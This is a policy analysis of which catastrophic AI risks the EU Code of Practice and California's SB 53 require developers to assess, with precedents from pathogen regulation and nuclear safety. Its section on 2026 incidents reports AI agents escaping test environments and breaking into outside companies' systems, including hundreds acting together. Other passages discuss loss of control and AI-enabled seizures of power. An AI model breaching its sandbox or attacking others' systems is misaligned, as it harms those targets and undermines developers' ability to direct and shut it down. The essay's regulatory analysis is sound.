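In an older case from biology, researchers measured what happened after a government listed particular dangers. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law prohibited the order. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. At first, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received these agents.

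The rules on select agents became much stricter after someone posted anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from possessing these agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required laboratories that held them to register. Researchers needed government clearance, and their laboratories had to meet new security standards. Morse (2015) explains this history in *Pathogen Security* and reviews the evidence on how the rules affected research.

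*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the main study. It analysed publications from before and after the new laws on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and compared them with publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse reports the study's figures for papers per $1 million of funding, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

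| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Funding for research on the listed pathogens and the number of papers on them both rose, but funding rose much faster. Dias and colleagues estimated that this research had become two to five times more expensive.

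The effect looks smaller beside the comparison organism, whose cost per paper also rose by about half, so microbiology was becoming more expensive in general. If the cost of research on the listed pathogens would otherwise have risen at the same rate, it increased by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even this remainder may not be due to the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal work in high-security laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants. Morse helped design the original list as an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so he had some reason to defend it, but these are serious gaps in the study.

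The government also sharply increased funding for work on bioterrorism at about the same time. Miller's *Bioterrorism Research* describes "unprecedented billions of dollars". A sudden increase can reduce papers per dollar for several years, because new laboratories are expensive and take time to produce results. Anthrax research might therefore have looked less productive after 2001 even without new security rules.

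In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades. Nearly all the scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed complained about paperwork, and they said limits on sending samples and entering laboratories had slowed their joint work. International collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola.

New scientists entered the field after the laws passed, though many soon left. More institutions also took part, so the rules did not concentrate the work in a few large laboratories. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of researchers said the government should regulate these agents, so researchers generally did not want to abolish the rules.

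Microbiologists and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) disagreed about whether the new money came at the expense of other research. In February 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter claiming that the NIH was awarding far fewer grants for other work on bacteria and yeast because biodefence had absorbed the funds. According to Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases claimed the opposite. Even if the microbiologists were right, the anthrax attacks may have caused the shift, in which case it would have happened without a list.

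Events can strongly affect research funding, as they did for Ebola. *Ebola research funding*, an analysis of investment between 1997 and 2015, found that average annual funding rose from about $35 million before 2014 to $337 million in 2014–2015, when a large epidemic struck West Africa. Much of the new money went to clinical trials. Ebola was on the select agent list both before and during the epidemic, so its listing can't explain the increase.

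The pathogen laws fell mostly on researchers who wanted to study a listed danger, whereas the Code falls mostly on developers and requires them to study listed risks. Listing an AI risk should therefore increase demand for research more directly than listing a pathogen did. But as in biology, some of the money will go to reports, security and finding qualified evaluators, so a company could double its CBRN budget without learning twice as much about the danger.

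The pathogen study is most useful as a model for research on AI. A similar study could compare how much testing is done for CBRN and for concentration of power, and what it costs, starting before the first draft of the Code in November 2024. It would also have to account for incidents, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could increase spending on cyber offence and loss of control regardless of what the Code requires, much as the epidemic increased spending on Ebola.

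## What the lists leave out, and whether short lists are justified

Four pathways to catastrophe fit badly into the European and American lists: harm that accumulates without one decisive event, gradual loss of human influence over institutions, concentration of power in a few hands, and simultaneous failure of widely used models. A large developer can comply with SB 53 without analysing any of them. The Code requires it to consider at least some of them, but often only briefly. The reasons for keeping lists short justify some of these omissions better than others, and are weakest for concentration of power.

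### Harm that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. The familiar one is a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system. The other builds up in stages:

1. AI systems cause many separate disruptions that are serious but limited, such as cyberattacks, false content, discrimination, mass surveillance and lost jobs.
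2. Over time the disruptions interact and weaken the things that help a society absorb shocks, including its markets, democratic institutions and social trust.
3. A fairly modest shock causes one of the weakened systems to fail.
4. Because the systems depend on each other, the failure spreads until society collapses.

The Code covers parts of this sequence. Cyber offence and manipulation are specified risks, and the examples in Appendix 1.1 include privacy, economic security and democratic processes. In the European Commission's text, a risk's ability to set off a chain reaction also counts towards treating it as systemic. But developers assess each risk separately, and only for their own models. Every developer could correctly conclude that its model adds little to any one harm, without any of them having to consider the combined effect of the harms.

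Signatories have to report more kinds of harm than they have to assess. If a model's involvement leads to a death, serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, the developer must report it to the AI Office, along with any related patterns found in its monitoring. The office could use these reports to notice harms building up, but only harms that somebody had traced to a model.

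SB 53 excludes the build-up because it requires the harm to come "from a single incident" (AGORA's copy). The final shock might qualify if a frontier model caused it in one of the listed ways, but the years of damage that made it so destructive would not. This pathway would also be hard to write into a statute, because Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds lie, so a developer would have no level of damage to test for.

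### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society's main systems through a series of small advances in AI. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI system. They extend earlier studies of how AI might affect particular systems, such as the economy, to society as a whole.

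*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces one version step by step. AI systems become good at many kinds of work, so organisations use them widely. People then lose their jobs, can no longer afford basic necessities, and end up with little control over their own lives.

The Code's definition of loss of control does not cover this, because the definition concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". In Chin's scenario, operators might still control every model. A government could switch off the systems that run its tax office, for example, but might no longer have the staff to collect taxes without them.

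A developer could still identify the pathway as a risk to economic security or democratic processes, and it is more likely to pass the Code's test than many unlisted risks. Replacing skilled workers depends on advanced capabilities, and the effect would spread through the businesses that build on a model. A recital in the text by Samwald and colleagues also says that developers should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. SB 53 doesn't give developers a similar way to include the pathway. The models in this scenario do what their users want, so they don't evade anyone's control, and no incident happens.

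*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. This objection weakens *Gradual Disempowerment* more, because people might keep much of their influence if AI stopped improving before it could replace most of them. Many of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's account come from AI systems that already exist, so those disruptions could continue even if progress stalled.

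### Concentration of power

Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs many other people to cooperate. When the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973, the plotters needed soldiers to follow orders, and a coup can fail if enough soldiers refuse. Chin uses the coup as an analogy for a sudden takeover by an AI system, but it fits human plotters at least as well.

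AI could remove that obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a small group controlling them would need far fewer people to cooperate. The group could also use AI surveillance, which Chin mentions as another danger, to find and suppress its opponents. Strikes and mass resignations would be less effective against a government that no longer depended on the people taking part.

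Concentration of power is the only one of the four pathways that the Code explicitly names, and it appears only as an example. Some methods of seizing power fall under specified risks. Manipulation includes the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers", so a developer must consider whether its model could deceive a general or a minister. The Code's security rules also define insider threats to include hostile operations by a company's own senior management, so a developer must protect its unreleased models from its executives as well as from spies. But those rules mainly cover theft, leaks and sabotage, and would do little to stop a chief executive from using a model to gain political power with the board's approval.

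SB 53 excludes most versions of this pathway for several independent reasons. A bloodless seizure of power might cause no deaths or property damage. A model that obeys the plotters is not evading its user's control, and any cyberattacks it carried out under their supervision would not count either. The statute also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and a government could rely on that exclusion while courts were still deciding whether it had acted lawfully.

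### Simultaneous failure

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two ways in which widely used models could fail together. In the first, hundreds of products depend on one model. If that model is biased, for example, the same error appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, and a customer who switches to another product may find the same fault. In the second, institutions use different models that developers trained on similar data or built in similar ways, so the models react alike under stress, as when many trading systems sell at once and worsen a fall in prices.

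Trading algorithms did something like this on 6 May 2010. Chin recounts how one large sale of futures contracts, followed by selling by high-frequency algorithms, wiped almost $1 trillion off US share prices. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, but the market had taken years to become so dependent on automated trading.

The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, and it names unreliable performance and interactions between AI systems as possible sources of risk. The difficulty is that a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues give three possible readings of those words:

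- The *kind* of harm must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude most risks, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The kind of harm can be old, but the *level* of risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models.
- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too, such as writing text.

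Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading best fits the Act and the AI Office's guidelines. That reading mostly excludes simultaneous failure, because the danger depends more on how many organisations use a model than on how advanced it is. A new model may even be more reliable than the one it replaces. Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model loses its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though people use it as widely as before.

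SB 53 leaves this pathway out for a different reason. Suppose a faulty update to a frontier model leads hospitals across California to give patients the wrong dose of a drug, and 100 people die. The deaths are above the law's minimum and arguably come from a single incident. But the model hasn't helped anyone make a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a mistake is unlikely to count as murder or assault. The risk of such an accident therefore probably doesn't qualify as a "catastrophic risk" under the law.

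### Unlisted risks and risks that are hard to test

A list can omit pathways that evaluators could test for and include risks that are very hard to test. The Code has always required work on manipulation, but OpenAI still has no published tiers for it. By contrast, evaluators could already test part of the danger from concentration of power. They could ask a model to help an official stay in office illegally, for example by drafting orders to ignore a court, and record whether it complies. They could start from the Code's mention of "lawlessness", a model's tendency to disregard legal duties, as a possible source of systemic risk.

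| | Tests of one model before release can show a lot | Tests of one model before release can show only a little |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the Code | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber offence | Manipulation of large populations |
| Not required by the Code | Willingness to help someone seize power illegally | Accumulating harm; gradual loss of influence; failures across several models |

Chin's classification helps to explain the right-hand column. Chin treats CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control as risks in which one agent causes harm by a fairly direct route, whereas gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback between them. A developer that tests its own model before release looks for direct routes to harm. If legislators simply added gradual loss of control to the required list, developers would have to assess it with methods that don't suit it.

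### The argument for short lists

The argument for short lists is that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could do the greatest damage and leave the least time to repair it, so developers should deal with them first. A World Internet Conference report recommends dangerous-capability tests and thresholds before release where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends sustained monitoring where effects build up and people have longer to intervene.

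However, severity alone does not separate the listed risks from the unlisted ones. Kasirzadeh's paper and the one by Kulveit and colleagues both describe permanent catastrophes, while an incident that kills 51 people can meet SB 53's definition. A defender of short lists could reply that speed matters more than the eventual damage, because a society that is losing influence slowly can still change course. This is a good reason to leave gradual pathways out of pre-release testing if somebody monitors them, but not to leave out a seizure of power, which could be both sudden and lasting, like the coup in Chile that led to 17 years of dictatorship.

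Drafters can also argue that developers need risks they can tie to a measurable capability. For example, an evaluator can check whether a model helps with a particular step in making a pathogen. But in Chin's scenario of gradual loss, the dangerous capability is general competence at work, which customers also pay for. That makes it hard to set a threshold that would stop a harmful model without stopping a useful one.

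But what people can measure depends partly on what they have already chosen to study. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and which tools it uses. An unlisted risk may stay hard to measure because nobody has had a reason to build tests for it. Defenders of short lists might reply that a duty to run tests that don't exist can produce paperwork instead of safety. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier critics who worried that the Act's duties could become "risk theatre", giving an appearance of control while leaving the actual risks uncertain. OpenAI's brief entry on manipulation somewhat supports that worry. It may be better for a regulator to pay for the first tests, as the Commission has done for manipulation, and to require developers to run them later.

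A further premise is that developers are well placed to prevent the listed harms. They can train a model to refuse to help with weapons, but they can't run a welfare system for people who lose their jobs. Chin accepts that developers can't control many catastrophic risks, and that much of the work on gradual loss of control needs to happen later, as society adopts AI. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think prevention will take international coordination, broad regulation and major changes in society.

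Developers can do something about a wider range of harms than the lists suggest. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) supports this with a survey of 76 experts on subjects including CBRN, critical infrastructure, democratic processes and discrimination. The experts were asked about 27 safety measures and considered many of them technically feasible and effective against various systemic risks. The highest-rated measures were incident reporting and security information sharing, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The survey collected opinions about what would work and did not measure what had worked.

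Developers are well placed to make a seizure of power harder, because they decide who can use their most capable models and whether the models refuse unlawful orders. But they have a conflict of interest that they don't have with bioweapons, since a developer's executives, or a government that is its largest customer, could be the ones who gain power. A company's own assessment of this risk would therefore need more outside scrutiny than its assessment of CBRN risks, which is a reason to list the risk rather than leave it to the company's discretion.

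Regulators also have few staff. In their statement in the European Commission's text, the Code's chairs praise the AI Office's employees but warn that they constantly face urgent deadlines and that it is "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it means for the office's work. An office in that position can reasonably focus on a few risks.

However, a shortage of inspectors is a reason to set priorities for inspections, and developers could still assess more risks than the office has time to check. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit duties to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement. They object to writing such limits into the definition of systemic risk, because this implies that less advanced models are safe. A defender of short lists could raise the serious concern that companies will do poor work on any assessment that nobody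 reads. But the shortage also makes a short list more dangerous, because the office is less likely to notice when an unlisted risk grows. The chairs recommended a separate foresight unit to follow new developments.

The last premise is that other laws cover the risks that the lists leave out. CDT found that those laws leave gaps in protecting fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues add that the AI Act relies partly on the Digital Services Act. Under recital 118, a very large platform that builds a model into its service is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties unless a significant systemic risk emerges that the Digital Services Act does not cover. They think this can work only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. They give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X, the social network that also spread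 them.

Lawmakers can fill such gaps afterwards, as the EU did when it banned AI systems that generate these images. That works for visible harm that leaves the legislature able to respond, but not for concentration of power. Every democracy already prohibits coups, but those laws depend on police, soldiers and judges being willing to enforce them, and AI could allow someone to seize power without their cooperation.

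These arguments give the Code's chairs a good case for requiring intensive tests of only a few risks, but they don't justify letting a developer drop the others without telling the public why. The EU could require developers to publish a short explanation for each example in Appendix 1.1 that they reject, much as METR's example framework does. This would take far less work than a full set of evaluations and would give outside researchers something specific to dispute.

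### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems during testing or training. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which in 2024 had called loss of control speculative.

That charge is now much harder to defend, because the agents went beyond their test environments and reached real targets. Hugging Face's related complaint, that loss of control is not clearly defined, still has some merit. The break-in could count as loss of control, cyber offence or both. Under the Code's definition, that depends partly on whether OpenAI could still reliably direct the agents and shut them down. If it stopped them only after they had attacked another company, it could shut them down but had not reliably directed them.

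The incidents are much weaker evidence that loss of control will become catastrophic. They caused far less harm than SB 53's minimum, and they happened during testing and training, before the public could use the models. Breaking out of a test does not show that an agent would resist being shut down, or that it could keep running for long outside its developer's computers.

Supporters of short lists can take some encouragement from this. The drafters relied largely on forecasts when they listed loss of control and cyber offence, and both risks have since appeared in a milder form. In each case, a single company controlled the agents and could have contained them better, which supports the premise that developers are well placed to prevent listed harms. However, listing these risks did not prevent the break-ins, even though the Code already calls for developers to use sandboxes, or isolated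 computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

Critics can also draw on this history. The drafters listed loss of control without waiting for a real incident, so the absence of an AI-assisted coup is a weak reason to leave out concentration of power. A defender could fairly object that people can imagine any number of disasters that have never happened, and that loss of control at least had an established body of research behind it. Drafters should therefore judge an unlisted pathway by its mechanism and by trends in the relevant capabilities, as well as by past incidents.

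The timing of the incidents shows a difference between the two laws. SB 53 covers risks from developing a model and using it internally, but a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it deploys the model. Giving someone access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Agents could therefore break into another company's systems months before the developer had to publish anything about the agents' catastrophic risks.

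The Code requires developers to run lighter tests throughout development and to take account of "near misses", situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires a developer to reassess its framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. This makes better use of small warnings than a threshold set at a fixed number of deaths.

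In the Hugging Face case, a listed risk also took an unexpected form. Chin classified cyber offence and sudden loss of control as single-agent risks, but hundreds of agents took part in this attack. The Code does list "colluding" with other AI systems as a tendency that can create systemic risk. But a developer that tested its agents only one at a time could complete a loss-of-control evaluation and still miss what they would do together.

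## How easily the lists can be changed

California's legislature can rewrite SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk with an ordinary bill, and the EU's AI Office can organise a revision of the Code's list. Neither list appears to have changed by early December 2026, even after that year's incidents with AI agents. Both lists are new, so this is weak evidence of what will happen when one needs changing. The revision rules, the behaviour of other lawmakers and the history of nuclear safety are better evidence.

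### California's review clause

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not included. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the department must consider new scientific literature and accepted standards, but only to keep the law aimed at the most advanced models and well-resourced companies. The legislature noted in its findings that smaller firms' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but it made no similar remark about new kinds of risk.

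To add a risk to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the legislature would have to amend the definition in two places, because it repeated the definition in the Labor Code to protect whistleblowers. If it changed only the main definition, employees could safely report a breach of the new duty but might have no protection for reporting the danger itself. Cities and counties can't set their own rules, because SB 53 overrides local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

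Legislators will also see evidence mostly about risks already on the list. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send them an annual summary of critical safety incidents, without company names. If a model helped an official to stay in office illegally, the developer would normally not have to report it, and legislators could mistake the lack of reports for evidence that the risk is low.

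### Routes for changing the Code

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). The first review is due by July 2027, counting from publication. The office may also organise an earlier update in response to "changes in the risk landscape". In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs had asked for a review less thorough than the original nine-month process, plus emergency updates "only in very rare and exceptional cases". The Commission mentions a possible streamlined process but no emergency one.

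Companies have some bargaining power over a revision, because the Commission would invite signatories to sign the updated text and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. But a company outside the Code has to show the AI Office how its own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information.

The AI Office can also bring a new risk to developers' attention without changing the list. Under Measure 2.1, developers looking for further systemic risks must take account of relevant information from the office, its scientific panel of independent experts, or bodies that the office has endorsed for this purpose. If the panel published a study of how AI models could concentrate power, every signatory would have to consider it, but could still decide that the risk wasn't systemic.

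Formal guidance would be harder to set aside. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories accept that the Code must be read "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The office could therefore explain, without needing new signatures, when concentration of power meets the Act's three conditions. A court could still reject guidance that stretched the Act too far. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can also alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if that risk is not one of the four specified risks.

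Measure 1.3 requires each developer to assess the adequacy of its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A serious incident, a near miss or a change in a model's capabilities could trigger an early assessment. The developer must consider how it expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months, and explain any update in a changelog. It must send the AI Office the unredacted result within five business days.

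| Route | Who decides | Could it add a required risk? | Could it remove one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | Yes | Yes |
| Annual review of SB 53's definitions | Department of Technology advises; legislature decides | Outside the review's scope | Outside the review's scope |
| Revising the Code | AI Office organises; companies choose whether to sign | Yes | Yes |
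| AI Office guidance | AI Office | No, but it could make a risk hard to reject | No |
| Information from the office or panel | Each developer weighs it | No | No |
| Framework assessment under Measure 1.3 | Each developer | Only for itself | No |

Under the Code, a developer can take on a fifth risk fairly quickly, but only a full revision of the Code can release it from one of the four already listed. An entrenched list is therefore more likely to keep developers working on a risk that has shrunk than to completely prevent them from studying a new one.

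### What people asked for after the agent incidents

Most proposals in 2026 concerned when the rules apply and how strictly officials enforce them. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was the first major developer to seek changes to it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

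The Hugging Face break-in triggered no duty under SB 53. OpenAI's proposed wording would probably cover a similar break-in without requiring 50 casualties. But the wording is narrow, and might not cover an agent that wrecked another company's servers without exposing any information. The proposal would give California earlier warning of one kind of cyber incident, but it would not add a pathway to the definition of catastrophe.

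Three European campaign groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also worked within the existing list. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, they asked for full enforcement of the Code, more capacity to check developers' claims, and an international board on AI stability. They had little reason to ask for new categories, because the incidents involved cyber offence and loss of control, which the Code already covers.

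The Commission has meanwhile been explaining the existing text. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff. According to CADE, the signatory taskforce's July meeting also dealt with implementation. None of this is strong evidence that the lists are entrenched, because the incidents created an occasion to revise them but gave nobody a good reason to remove or replace a category.

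The AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera in November as one of its two co-chairs for the next two years, which may matter more for the 2027 review. She had publicly criticised the removal of discrimination from the required list in 2025. The forum can only advise, but its members have already discussed working on AI companions and AI agents, neither of which is a category in the Code.

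### Copied definitions and a federal standard

Once several states have copied a definition, each has to amend its own law to change it. If California added a risk in 2027, New York and Illinois would keep the old list until they did so. But lawmakers who copy a text can also add to it. Utah's failed bill used California's compute and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that it also required a child protection plan for chatbots that have a million monthly users and that minors might reach. California's definition of catastrophe includes nothing comparable on child protection.

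Congress is now considering a version of the same template. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The sponsors later split up the draft, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and put its rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

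The bill's definition closely follows California's. But its weapons item covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as CBRN weapons, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California had dropped assistance with cyberattacks during its own negotiations. The federal drafters restored at least part of it less than ten months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, even though they were reusing California's template.

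A federal list could still be harder to change later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California could easily amend its law because it passes hundreds of bills a year, whereas Congress can take years even when most people agree. The group wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which models and developers a law covers, and which framework elements and incidents companies must report. It does not ask for the agency to be able to adjust the definition of catastrophic risk, so the agency could update the reporting rules while the list of risks stayed as Congress wrote it.

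Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the FRONTIER Act's model of independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing a testing method into law, so competing verifiers could improve their methods over time. That flexibility would help with listed risks, but the verifiers would still judge how well a company had reduced catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

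The bill as introduced would largely have stopped states from going further, but on 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then presumably add concentration of power to its own list, though someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. The sponsors had not yet published the full revised text.

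The earlier draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws on how companies build AI models. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different approach that senators were drafting. Their bill would place a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state laws. A broadly written duty of care could cover harms that no list names. The prospects of all these proposals changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues think that states may move faster than the new Congress (*November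 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Standards, tests and company preferences

Technical standards could make the categories harder to change than the laws do. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the Code's recitals allow signatories to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. Under the AI Act, a harmonised European standard could eventually replace the Code as a way to show compliance. If its drafters repeated the four risks, officials would have to revise the standard as well as the Code to change the list, and international standards bodies typically review their texts only every five years. No such standard appears to have settled the list yet, and drafting one would also be an opportunity to add a risk.

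Firmer evidence shows that money and staff are committed to the current categories. The Commission's CBRN contractors have three years of work, so they will probably still be building tests when the first review of the Code is due. The larger danger is circular reasoning. When the chairs chose the required risks in 2024, they favoured those that developers or scientists had an established way to assess. If reviewers use that criterion again in 2027, two years of testing that the list required will count in favour of keeping the list.

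However, developers sometimes drop a category despite existing work on it. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear weapons in 2025. A developer loses far less by abandoning a set of test questions than by abandoning a factory or a laboratory.

Companies also prefer one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel described by Keith that differing state definitions would create uncertainty for developers. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

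This preference for uniform rules can spread a new category as well as block one. If the EU added a fifth required risk, OpenAI would probably add it to the document it also uses to comply with SB 53, as it did with manipulation. But OpenAI would also have a reason to argue against the addition beforehand, because a duty from one jurisdiction would affect its commitments everywhere.

### How much the categories have already moved

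The strongest evidence that the lists aren't entrenched is how much they changed during drafting. The EU's drafters cut the required risks from six to four in four months, and California narrowed SB 1047's cyber clause when it wrote SB 53. But a draft is easier to change than a law that companies have already organised their work around, so these cases are better evidence of how lawmakers choose categories than of how long they keep them.

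Changes after enactment are more informative. New York replaced much of its RAISE Act, including the definition of the harms it covers, about three months after the governor signed it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges to it, with a law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Within two years of the AI Act's entry into force, the EU amended it to ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

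Legislators therefore reopen AI laws quickly, but their changes are less encouraging for anyone who wants a longer list of catastrophes. New York moved closer to California's text, Colorado reduced its requirements, and the EU responded to a harm people could already see.

The revoked Executive Order 14110 is harder to interpret. Eight months after President Trump rescinded it, California used versions of its three examples (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control) in SB 53. Legislators may have reused familiar text out of habit, or they may have agreed that these were the right dangers. There is some evidence for agreement, because Trump's administration had no wish to preserve Biden's policy, yet *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) named cyberattacks and CBRN weapons among the national security risks that the most powerful models might pose. It did not name evasion of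 human control alongside them, so the case for agreement is weaker for that category.

A category may survive out of habit or because people still agree that it belongs on the list, and its survival alone doesn't show which. If tests repeatedly showed that the newest models gave attackers no useful help with chemical weapons, and regulators still demanded the same work, habit would be the better explanation. The incidents of 2026 gave lawmakers more reason to keep the categories of cyber offence and loss of control.

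### The nuclear precedent

For decades, American nuclear regulators worked with a short list of design-basis accidents, which a plant's designers had to assume could happen and its safety systems had to handle without endangering the public. For water-cooled reactors, the most prominent was a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying coolant. The water would escape within seconds, while radioactive decay kept heating the fuel after the reactor shut down. Emergency pumps therefore had to flood the core before the metal around the fuel overheated. After more than a year of hearings, the regulator set a limit of 2,200°F for that metal, effective in 1974.

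Engineers treated the large break as a bounding case, meaning that a plant that could survive the worst break should also survive smaller ones. The rules required analysis of a range of break sizes, but the largest received most of the attention, and the government built a test reactor in Idaho to study it. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated that small breaks and ordinary malfunctions contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. Research and training mostly did not change in response.

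On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve opened and then stuck open, so coolant leaked out. The operators thought the valve had closed because they relied on an indicator light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They also misread their instruments as showing too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The leak went on for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

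President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. In its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, the commission concluded that regulators and the industry had concentrated too heavily on large-break accidents, which happen so fast that equipment has to respond automatically. Smaller accidents develop slowly, and the outcome can depend on what the operators do. The commission thought that combinations of minor failures deserved thorough study because they were much more likely. It also criticised the regulators for treating compliance with their rules as if it were the same as safety.

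The industry had already had a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

Attention shifted quickly after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered new analyses of small breaks, direct indicators of valve position, and better training and control rooms. The Idaho test reactor was running small-break experiments before the end of 1979. In 1988 the commission asked every plant to look for its vulnerabilities to severe accidents. Yet the large pipe break stayed in the rules. In 2005 the commission proposed easing the requirements for the largest breaks, which it considered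 very unlikely, but it dropped the proposal in 2016.

The Code's rules on near misses address the mistake at Davis-Besse, provided that developers use them. Otherwise the comparison is limited in two ways. The AI lists don't rest on a bounding case, since nobody claims that a model that passes a bioweapons test is also safe from misuse in a coup. The small leak was also a neglected form of an accident already on the list, so the closest AI parallel is a developer that tests its agents one at a time and misses what hundreds of them do together.

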